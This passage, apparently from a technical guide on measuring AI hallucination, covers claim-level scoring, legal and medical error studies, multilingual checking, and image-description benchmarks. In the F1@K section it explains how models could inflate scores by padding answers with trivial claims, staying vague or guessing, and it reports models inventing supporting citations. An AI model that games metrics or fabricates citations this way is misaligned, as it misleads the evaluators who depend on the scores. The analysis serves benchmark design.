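The researchers who developed SAFE avoided the need for a list by choosing a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has S supported claims and X unsupported ones, then

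precision = S / (S + X)

recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For an answer with no more than K supported claims, this simplifies to 2S / (S + X + K). With K set at 64, an answer with 30 supported and 6 unsupported claims scores 60 / 100, or 0.60. One with 64 supported and 20 unsupported claims scores 128 / 148, or 0.86, although its precision is lower (76% against 83%). The result depends on K:

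| Answer | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 supported, 6 unsupported | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 64 supported, 20 unsupported | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The shorter answer scores higher when K is 32 and lower when K is 64. Using a single K for every prompt also unfairly penalizes some good answers. If a user asks for a brief summary and gets ten claims, all supported, the F1@64 score is only 0.27. An evaluator can choose a separate K for each type of prompt, perhaps the median number of supported claims in answers from several models. Each K then has to stay fixed, because adding a wordy model to the comparison could otherwise raise K and lower every other model's score.

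F1@K can also reward guessing. Adding a claim that has probability q of being supported raises S by q on average and S + X by 1. While S is below K, this improves the expected score if q is greater than S / (S + X + K), which is half the current score. A model with a score of 0.60 gains from adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of being supported. If it added ten claims and only four were supported, its score would rise to 0.62. Once an answer has K supported claims, adding another improves the expected score only if q is greater than the answer's precision.

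A length penalty gives models less incentive to write more. One version multiplies precision by exp(1 − m/n) when the number of claims in an answer, n, is below a minimum, m. With a minimum of ten, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 37%, and one with nine scores 89%. Length beyond ten claims earns no extra credit, but a model can still reach the minimum by adding trivial statements.

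### Padding, vagueness and required facts

F1@64 is especially easy to inflate by padding an answer with trivial claims. Adding 34 trivial facts, such as that Marie Curie was a person, to the answer with 30 supported and 6 unsupported claims would raise its score from 0.60 to 0.96 without correcting any errors. Filters such as Core remove trivial claims, but claims irrelevant to the question need a separate check.

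A model can also avoid errors by being vague, as in the FACTS Grounding example. "Curie was born in Europe in the nineteenth century" is less likely to be wrong than "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", and a judge that checks only for support will accept both. Adding more vague claims would raise the score further.

One remedy is to list the required facts, and how detailed each must be, before seeing any answers. Recall is then the fraction of those facts that the answer states correctly. If the list includes Curie's year of birth, "the nineteenth century" doesn't count. The study of short and long answers by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used this approach, asking for five specified facts in each long question.

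The two kinds of recall can rank answers differently. Suppose a list has ten required facts. One answer makes 30 supported claims and covers four of them, while another makes 15 and covers nine. If neither makes any unsupported claims, their F1@64 scores are 0.64 and 0.38, but their recall against the list is 40% and 90%. The second answer is more useful to someone who needs those facts.

Writing the list takes work, and people may disagree about what belongs on it, especially for an open request such as a biography. Having two people write separate lists would show how much they disagree. Scoring against the list gives no credit for other useful facts and doesn't penalise false additions, so the evaluator still needs to measure precision.

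Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 120 legal assignments, penalizes both missing content and hallucinations. Three judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria, and its score is the share of judges who find that it meets every criterion. Work that contains a material hallucination scores zero. A model can't do well by abstaining, because it would fail the criteria, and padding risks adding a hallucination without earning credit. But work with one material hallucination scores the same as work with twenty, so the score can miss real improvements. It also depends on how the judges interpret "material".

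## Law, medicine and languages other than English

An ordinary annotator can use a search engine to check when a bridge opened. A legal memo, a doctor's note or an answer about traditional Bahraini fishing terms is harder to check, because the evidence may not be on the open web and the annotator may not understand the evidence.

### Invented, misdescribed and outdated law

Legal answers usually rest on court decisions or statutes, which lawyers call authorities. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers, and found three kinds of error that need different checks:

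| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The authority doesn't exist | Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that isn't there | Look up the citation |
| The authority exists but says something else | Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* | Read the decision |
| The law has changed | Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 | Look up later decisions |

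The first check is the easiest to automate, but it should also confirm that the citation belongs to the named case.

A checker that looks for matching sentences in a court decision can accept a false description of the case, because decisions also report the parties' arguments. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court noted that the company had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool presented the company's position as the court's own.

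To detect outdated law, an evaluator needs a citator, a database such as Shepard's that records how later decisions treated a case. Checking only the cited case may not be enough, so the evaluator also has to check that the legal rule applies in the relevant court on the relevant date. In the abortion example, Lexis+ AI cited a decision that no court had overturned, but relied on its description of an older case that the Supreme Court had overruled.

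### Large Legal Fictions

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested how accurately general-purpose chatbots answered questions about US federal cases without access to a legal database. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

Existing databases supplied the answers to nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the majority opinion. The hallucination rate was the share of all replies that were wrong, with abstentions counted as not hallucinated. It ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

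These rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would get a wrong answer. The sample was spread evenly over the years, so it contained many obscure cases, and the models did better on prominent Supreme Court decisions than on lower-court ones. The rates also depend on the mix of questions. The models were wrong about half the time when asked whether two cases agreed, which is no better than guessing. They did well when asked whether a case existed, but this was partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case, and every case in the main test was real.

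The other five kinds of question, such as what a case's central holding was, had no answer key. Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. They report hallucination rates of at least 63% for central holdings and call these lower bounds, because the method misses false answers that a model repeats.

That lower bound applies to pairs of answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the other may be true. Contradictions in 63% of pairs therefore mean that at least 31.5% of individual answers are false, assuming GPT-4 identified the contradictions correctly.

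The researchers also asked the models about dissents that judges never wrote and asked in what year still-valid cases were overruled. Llama 2 rejected most of these false premises, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed. The researchers counted those replies as successes, so an evaluator using such questions should also check the reason a model gives.

### The Stanford study of commercial tools

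Magesh and colleagues tested tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts of cases, and 22 with a false premise.

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The study illustrates the labels with a question about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

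| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

Publishers had used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

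The last column below leaves out incomplete responses. The hallucination figures for Ask Practical Law AI are approximate because the published percentages don't quite add up:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

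Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a similar share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a full answer and was much less reliable when it did. With 202 questions, the 95% interval is about ± 5 points for a hallucination rate of 17% and ± 6.5 points for a rate of 33%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

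GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. It had no access to documents, and its prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged guessing.

People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written rules, relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). This is good agreement for such a difficult task, though about one label in seven differed.

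The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the published rates describe old products. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The study's definitions and question design are still useful for testing current tools.

### Newer legal tests

Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* reports much lower rates: 0.2% for the company's own legal assistant, 0.7% for Claude, 1.3% for ChatGPT and 1.9% for Gemini. But these rates are per sentence, while the Stanford study's are per response. If each sentence had an independent 1.9% chance of containing an error, about 28% of 17-sentence answers would contain at least one. The tasks also differ, and Harvey sells the product that did best. That product's rate corresponds to about three of 1,688 sentences.

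Harvey LAB-AA is a benchmark of legal assignments. Its first version, which Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced in July, didn't check for hallucinations, so a memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact that no criterion mentioned. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the revised version also compares every piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. Work with a material hallucination now scores zero. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor if it is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

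In early December 2026, the results included:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria among the 15 leading entries, but its work contained about 200 material hallucinations over 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law. These totals don't show how many tasks were affected, because one memo can contain several errors. GPT-6 Astra rarely hallucinated, but it scored low because it usually missed at least one criterion.

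Harvey describes the documents for each client matter as a closed set. An evaluator can use these documents to check what a contract says, but usually needs to add a citator check to find out whether a court decision cited in a memo is still good law. HalluHard's legal questions, by contrast, test the citations themselves.

### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Many similar incidents followed, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them. The number of such filings isn't a rate, though it is sometimes treated as a measure of how often legal AI hallucinates.

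Counts of court filings with invented citations can't be converted to a rate without the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, which is missing. If courts find invented citations in 200 of 100,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 400 of 400,000 the next, the count doubles while the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. The count also rises if judges and opposing lawyers start checking more carefully.

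A count of incidents is good evidence that chatbot errors reach real courts, and can show what kinds of people and tools are involved. Even with a denominator, it would not measure a model's error rate, because many people correct a chatbot's mistakes before filing and some errors in filings go unnoticed. Invented cases are the easiest to prove, so misdescribed and outdated ones are probably underrepresented.

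### Errors in medical notes

A hallucination rate can miss the most dangerous fault in a medical note. Suppose a patient says that penicillin gives her a rash and that her cough began on Monday:

| Note | Type of error | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| "No known allergies" | False statement | Major |
| No mention of the penicillin reaction | Omission | Major |
| "Cough began on Tuesday" | False statement | Minor |

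The first and third errors would count equally towards the rate and the second wouldn't count at all, although a doctor might prescribe penicillin after reading a note containing either of the first two. The evaluator therefore has to record omissions and severity separately, and needs clinicians to judge both.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) covers 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts of consultations. Doctors marked sentences in the notes that the transcript didn't support, and sentences in the transcripts whose relevant content was missing from the notes. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

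| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

Notes averaged 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions, so major omissions were more than three times as common. The hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, so the two can't simply be added.

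The figures pool results from 18 combinations of prompts and workflows that the researchers were comparing and trying to improve, so the figures don't describe any one product. They also measure faithfulness to the transcript, so a note that repeats a patient's mistake about a dose counts as correct.

### Open medical questions

Answers to medical questions can have far higher error rates. In HalluHard, when Claude Opus 4.5 answered without web search, 85.6% of the medical claims checked failed. HalluHard differs from the note-taking study in several ways that help explain the gap.

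The 1.47% and the 85.6% don't measure how much riskier one use is than the other, because the tasks and the scoring differ. A model writing a note works from the transcript, while a model answering without search relies on memory. HalluHard's questions are meant to be hard, whereas a consultation contains many simple statements that are easy to copy correctly. HalluHard also counts a correct statement about treatment as an error if its reference is faulty, and a note needs no references. The rate for notes is a share of all sentences, while HalluHard's is a share of selected claims.

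Medical advice also changes over time and differs between countries, so the evaluator should choose a guideline and its edition before the test starts. In the 2026 audit of answers about European cardiology guidelines, some claims that the automatic checker rejected followed a different version of the guidelines.

Omissions are harder to count in open answers than in notes, because there is no transcript to compare with. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark listed by Artificial Analysis, grades responses in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. A response can earn points for recommending emergency care, for example, or lose points for giving harmful advice, and more important criteria carry more points. The score therefore reflects omissions and, to some extent, their severity, but a low score doesn't show whether a model said something false or left something out.

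A test that covers both law and medicine doesn't necessarily show in which field models make more mistakes. Artificial Analysis charts AA-Omniscience results by field but scales the colours separately for each one, so readers can use the chart to compare models in law, but not to compare law with medicine.

### Measuring in other languages

Reference texts cover less in most languages than in English. If a Wikipedia edition has only a short article on a person, a checker that relies on it will mark many true claims as unsupported. Searching in English helps with well-known subjects but may find nothing about a village or a local politician.

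Translating an English test costs little, but some answers are no longer correct in the other language. English speakers say that a cat has nine lives, while Arabic speakers say seven, so the usual Arabic answer would be wrong under a translated answer key. A translated test also leaves out facts that matter mainly to speakers of the other language.

Automated judges and detectors tend to be weaker in languages with less training data, and human annotators are harder to find. Mu-SHROOM has human-marked errors in 14 languages, but thousands of languages have no such data. Annotators' local knowledge matters as well as their fluency, since an Arabic speaker from Morocco may not know the terms that Bahraini pearl divers used.

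*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapted FActScore to nine languages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote biographies of national leaders in each language, and the researchers translated the texts into English before splitting and checking them. English biographies were more accurate and contained more facts than those in other languages. Translation lets one English checker handle all the answers, which removes some differences between checkers. But a translation mistake can turn a true claim into a false one, and this can affect only answers that weren't already in English.

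A study of 30 languages, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), by the team that compared short and long answers, used a detector instead. The researchers translated English training data with marked errors, trained a multilingual detector on it, and ran the detector on answers from open models. They then corrected the detected rate:

estimated rate = detected rate × precision / recall

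Precision is the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the detector flags. If the detector flags 10% of words, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%, the estimated share of hallucinated words is 12%.

Models produced longer answers with more hallucinated words in languages that are well represented online. But the hallucination rate, adjusted for length, did not correlate with how well represented a language was. This seems to conflict with *Multi-FAct*, though the two studies used different models, questions and methods.

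The accuracy of the correction depends on the test data. People had marked errors in five languages, and the researchers used machine-made data for the rest. Both kinds of data gave similar estimates in those five languages, but the five are widely used, and the machine-made data may be worse in others. Precision also falls when errors are rarer, so using precision measured on text full of inserted errors can make the estimate too high for ordinary answers.

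### HalluScore and Arabic

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label every answer instead of relying on an automatic judge. They tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, most written by Arabic speakers and a few translated from TruthfulQA. One question asks which Saudi city's name refers to an elderly woman. The answer is Jeddah, which means "grandmother" in Arabic, so the question would make little sense in translation.

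One Arabic benchmark excludes law because legal answers differ too much between Arab countries for a single answer key. It also uses Modern Standard Arabic versions of questions originally in dialect, so its results don't measure how models handle spoken dialects.

A false answer counted as a factual hallucination only if the model presented it as fact, so "I don't know" and cautious replies didn't count. By that rule, GPT-5 hallucinated on 25.2% of the questions, Claude Opus 4 on 33.0%, GPT-4o on 41.2%, and Noon, a small Arabic model, on 85.0%.

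These rates are high largely because of how Alansari and Luqman chose the questions. They tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept only the 327 that at least three models got wrong. They then wrote 500 more based on what the models had got wrong. The average hallucination rate was at most 2/17, or 12%, on the 826 questions they dropped, compared with 58% on the final set.

Of the final questions, 308 concern Arab culture. The rates for the other 519 follow from the published percentages:

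| Model | Arab culture | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 49% |
| Allam (Arabic) | 69% | 68% |
| Jais (Arabic) | 76% | 83% |

All of the 17 models except Jais did worse on the cultural questions than on the whole set. Training on Arabic may have helped Allam and Jais with local knowledge, but both are small models that did badly overall. The cultural questions may also be harder because about half of them require historical knowledge.

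The study also counts correct answers with a false detail added. Its results table gives a rate of 0.03% for Claude Opus 4, but that would be a quarter of one answer out of 827. The figures are probably fractions labelled as percentages, which would make the rate 3%.

### Errors by the model and errors by the checker

HalluScore has no English version, so it can't show whether the models hallucinate more in Arabic than in English. Even when an evaluator asks the same questions in two languages, a difference in measured rates may come from the checker. Suppose a model makes false claims 10% of the time in three languages, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between them:

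| Language | Sensitivity | Specificity | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 95% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Language A | 80% | 85% | 10% | 21.5% |
| Language B | 50% | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

The model appears much worse in language A because the judge rejects more true claims, perhaps for lack of evidence. It appears better in language B because the judge misses more errors.

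*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024) found that no language model it tested gave consistently reliable scores across languages, and that limited Wikipedia coverage distorted the scores in languages with fewer resources.

To measure how much the judge contributes to a gap in error rates between languages, an evaluator can have people translate a few hundred claims with known verdicts and give the judge both versions with the same evidence. The claims are equally true in both languages, so any difference in verdicts comes from the judge or the translation. Repeating the test with evidence from each language's own sources shows how much sparse reference material adds to the gap. The evaluator should also have fluent speakers label a random sample of the model's real answers in each language, and use those labels to correct each language's measured error rate. If a gap remains, the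 model probably does make more errors in one language.

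## Errors in descriptions of images

When a model describes a picture, the picture takes the place of the source document. Suppose a photo shows a woman in a blue coat standing on a pavement and talking on a phone, with one dog in front of her and a street sign overhead. A model's description could go wrong in several ways:

| Type of error | Description | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Object | She is sitting on a bench | There is no bench |
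| Attribute | Her coat is red | The coat is blue |
| Count | She has two dogs | There is one dog |
| Relation | The dogs are behind her | The dog is in front of her |
| Text | The sign reads "Elm Road" | The sign reads "Elm Street" |

A person can check a description for errors by looking at the photo. Automatic methods usually compare the description with annotations instead, such as a list of the objects in the photo. If the list leaves out a woman's handbag, a model that correctly mentions it will appear to have invented it.

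### CHAIR and the length of captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which measures only invented objects. It has two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photo had no bench. The caption mentions three objects (woman, phone and bench), so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, or 33%. Its CHAIRₛ is 100%. Another model's caption left out the bench and scored 0% on both. The false caption still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to captions written by people, with 0.87 against 0.54.

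CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of photos, so it misses invented objects of other kinds, such as staircases. A list of synonyms matches words to the 80 objects, so "player" counts as a person, and a separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's labels with the objects named in human captions to decide what is really in a photo. People leave out objects that the labels include, but they also mention things like coffee tables, which COCO doesn't label because its category is "dining table". Using either source alone made the measured hallucination rates too high.

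Both rates depend heavily on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the same models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description" of COCO photos:

| Model and request | Average length | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, short caption | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA, brief description | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
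| MiniGPT-4, short caption | 24.7 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, brief description | 116.2 | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP, short caption | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP, brief description | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

A longer caption has more chances to include an invented object, which raises CHAIRₛ. CHAIRᵢ can rise too, probably because models mention the obvious objects first and guess more as they go on. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates, but its captions were also very short.

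An evaluator should therefore report coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions. If annotators list eight objects in the photo of the woman, three descriptions might score as follows:

| Description | Objects mentioned | Invented | CHAIRᵢ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman" | 1 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| The caption with the bench | 3 | 1 | 33% | 25% |
| A full paragraph | 8 | 2 | 25% | 75% |

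*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports coverage alongside CHAIR for 1,004 images annotated with 337 kinds of object. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, had a CHAIRᵢ of 4.6%, compared with 5.5% for Qwen-VL. But 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. Coverage explains the reversal, since GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL mentioned 49.4%. When the researchers shortened the descriptions, both coverage and the share of descriptions with an invented object tended to fall.

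AMBER calculates CHAIRᵢ by averaging the rates of individual descriptions, whereas the original pools the objects from all descriptions. If one of the three objects in one description is invented and none of the nine in another are, the average is 17%, but the pooled rate is 1/12, or 8%.

Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe each image "in detail" and limits them to 512 tokens, so its CHAIR scores aren't comparable with scores from a different prompt or token limit.

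### POPE's yes-or-no questions

To avoid the effect of length, Li and colleagues created POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" It uses 500 COCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three selections. For a photo of a desk with a laptop and keyboard, they might include:

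| Version | How POPE picks absent objects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | Giraffe |
| Popular | The most common objects in the collection | Person |
| Adversarial | Objects that most often appear with those in the photo | Computer mouse |

The adversarial version is usually the hardest. Based on the published figures, InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular one and 45% in the adversarial one.

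POPE's main score is F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes". A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%

A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50%, yet it is wrong about every absent object. MultiModal-GPT answered this way in the popular and adversarial versions of the test. A model that always answers "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero even though it never reports an absent object. The evaluator should therefore report the share of absent objects for which a model answers "yes".

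Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four prompt wordings, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA said "yes" to more than 95% of POPE's questions in the main test. A model that says "yes" this often will have an F1 close to 66.7% under almost any wording.

### What RePOPE changed

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photos by consensus. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong, mostly because annotators had missed something hard to see, such as a person behind glass, and 4.3% were ambiguous. A typical ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear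 counts as a bear.

RePOPE corrects the wrong answers and removes the ambiguous questions. The rankings of the 17 models changed considerably. These are averages over the three versions, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts:

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE | "Yes" to absent objects, POPE | "Yes" to absent objects, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 14.4% | 13.9% |
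| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 4.3% | 3.9% |

InternVL2.5-78B rose mainly because the old labels had counted its correct "no" answers as errors. Its recall increased from 83.1% to 93.4%. Its rate of false "yes" answers hardly changed, and even with the old labels it was less than a third of InternVL2.5-26B's. Comparing that rate instead of F1 would have shown the difference between the two models before the relabelling.

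In the random version, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, a larger effect than the averages show. Most of the additional errors came from questions that RePOPE changed from "yes" to "no", where the models had agreed with COCO's wrong label, as with the scooter. Few models had invented a randomly chosen object, so the relabeled questions made up about half of the new total.

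As with short factual questions, mistakes in the answer key can account for most of a good model's apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at an image. Under the original POPE key, 234 of those answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right and 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, leaving 56 errors. Many models now get more than 90% of both kinds of question right on RePOPE, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend also using a test in which the absent objects are harder to rule out.

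### Attributes, counts and relations

AMBER extends yes-or-no questions beyond objects. It asks about an object's state (such as its colour), its number and its action, using both true and false descriptions. A dog that is lying down, for example, can produce a question about whether it is running. AMBER's only relation is direct contact between two objects, so it doesn't test whether a model confuses left with right. The results from 2023 include these accuracies:

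| Model | Absent objects | State | Number | Action | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 89.6% | 76.5% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 83.5% | 79.3% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.5% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 9.4% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The first column isn't comparable with the others, because the right answer to every question in it is "no". A model that always said "no" would score 100% there, and mPLUG-Owl scored 9.4% because it nearly always said "yes".

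These questions also don't measure how often a model makes such mistakes in its own descriptions. Naming an object or attribute in the question may prompt an error that the model wouldn't otherwise make, and the questions miss errors that the evaluator didn't think to ask about.

### Checking free descriptions claim by claim

To measure errors in free descriptions, an evaluator can split them into claims, as with long answers, and have a person or a model that can read images check each claim against the picture. The faulty description of the woman makes seven claims:

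1. There is a woman.
2. She is talking on a phone.
3. She is sitting on a bench.
4. Her coat is red.
5. She has two dogs.
6. The dogs are behind her.
7. The sign reads "Elm Road".

Five of the seven claims are false, an error rate of 71%. CHAIR would recognise four objects (the woman, phone, bench and dogs) and count only the bench as invented, giving a CHAIRᵢ of 25%. The claim-by-claim check needs a label for claims that can't be checked against the picture, such as that the woman is calling her sister. A judge may make the same mistake about the picture as the model it is checking, so people should label a sample.

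In the study of video citations mentioned earlier, Wan and colleagues check claims one by one against video and sound. Each citation gives a time and a type of input, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. Their automatic method picks out the sentences that describe something observable, splits them into single facts, and checks each fact against the cited segments. It leaves out sentences that only draw conclusions, since no segment could show those conclusions directly.

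They tested this on 100 questions from each of two video collections. On Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning, two of the models had the same accuracy but very different citation scores:

| Model | Correct answers | Observable sentences with a citation | Citation F1 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.0% | 88.2% | 64.5% | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.0% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 41.8 |

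Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models often answer from memory and invent supporting citations. But Gemini 3 Pro's citations were slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash's, and Pro's combined score was lower because it cited evidence for fewer sentences. Models that can't process sound gave a clearer example of invention, citing the audio in up to 31.6% of their references.

The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, compared with 0.58 for the best judge that scored whole sentences. The model that decided whether a citation supported a fact was less reliable on individual verdicts, with an F1 of about 73%, so the method is better for comparing systems than for finding a particular bad citation.

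### Misreading the picture or misremembering the facts

Suppose a model sees a photo of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and says that it opened in 1937. The model may have mistaken it for the Golden Gate Bridge, which did open that year, or recognised it and remembered the wrong date. An evaluator can find out by asking two further questions. One shows the photo and asks for the bridge's name, and the other asks in text alone when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened:

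| Names the bridge | Knows the date | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misread the picture |
| Yes | No | Wrong background knowledge |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Failed to combine the two |

*VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separately tests a model's ability to recognize what is in an image and its ability to recall facts. An overall error rate can't show which ability a model lacks, and developers would have to address each weakness differently. On questions that require both abilities, GPT-4o answered just over 60% correctly, and just over 30% on a harder subset.

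A model may also answer from memory even when a picture contradicts what it has learned. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by asking the same question about an original image and an edited one, or first without an image and then with one. Without a map, GPT-4V correctly answered a question about which US state is farthest north. The researchers then showed it a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, and it gave the same answer, which was now wrong. They classify this as a "language hallucination", meaning that the model relied on memory instead of the picture. If a model answers incorrectly about the original image, they generally classify the error as a "visual illusion".

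GPT-4V answered 67.6% of the individual questions correctly but got every version right for only 31.4% of the questions. By the researchers' rules, 46% of its failures were visual illusions, 22% were language hallucinations, and the rest were mixed or uncertain. These shares are rough, because a model that fails to detect an edit gives the same answer as one that detects it but relies on memory. Asking the model to read out the labels on the edited map would help distinguish the two cases.

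Later studies often have a language model sort the errors, and its instructions affect the result. In *Seeing with You* (2026), the model picks one main cause and must choose perception whenever a misreading led to the later mistakes. *MMErroR* (2026) avoids mixed cases by using chains of reasoning that each contain exactly one error, and tests whether models can identify its type. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0% of a model's errors to perception, but the tasks were visual reasoning problems, so the share could be quite different for descriptions of ordinary photos.

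## Why published hallucination rates differ

Published hallucination rates run from under 1% to more than 80%, depending on the model and the test. The examples below come from OpenAI, Artificial Analysis, the HalluHard and clinical-note studies, the software company Vectara, and a study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC:

| Rate | Model | Prompts and tools | Errors, and out of what | Judge | Date |
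|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims, out of all claims | Language model with web access | December 2025 |
| 1.5% | 18 setups for writing clinical notes | Transcript supplied | Unsupported sentences, out of all sentences | Doctors | 2025 |
| 3.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Article supplied | Unfaithful summaries, out of all summaries | Classifier | Late 2025 |
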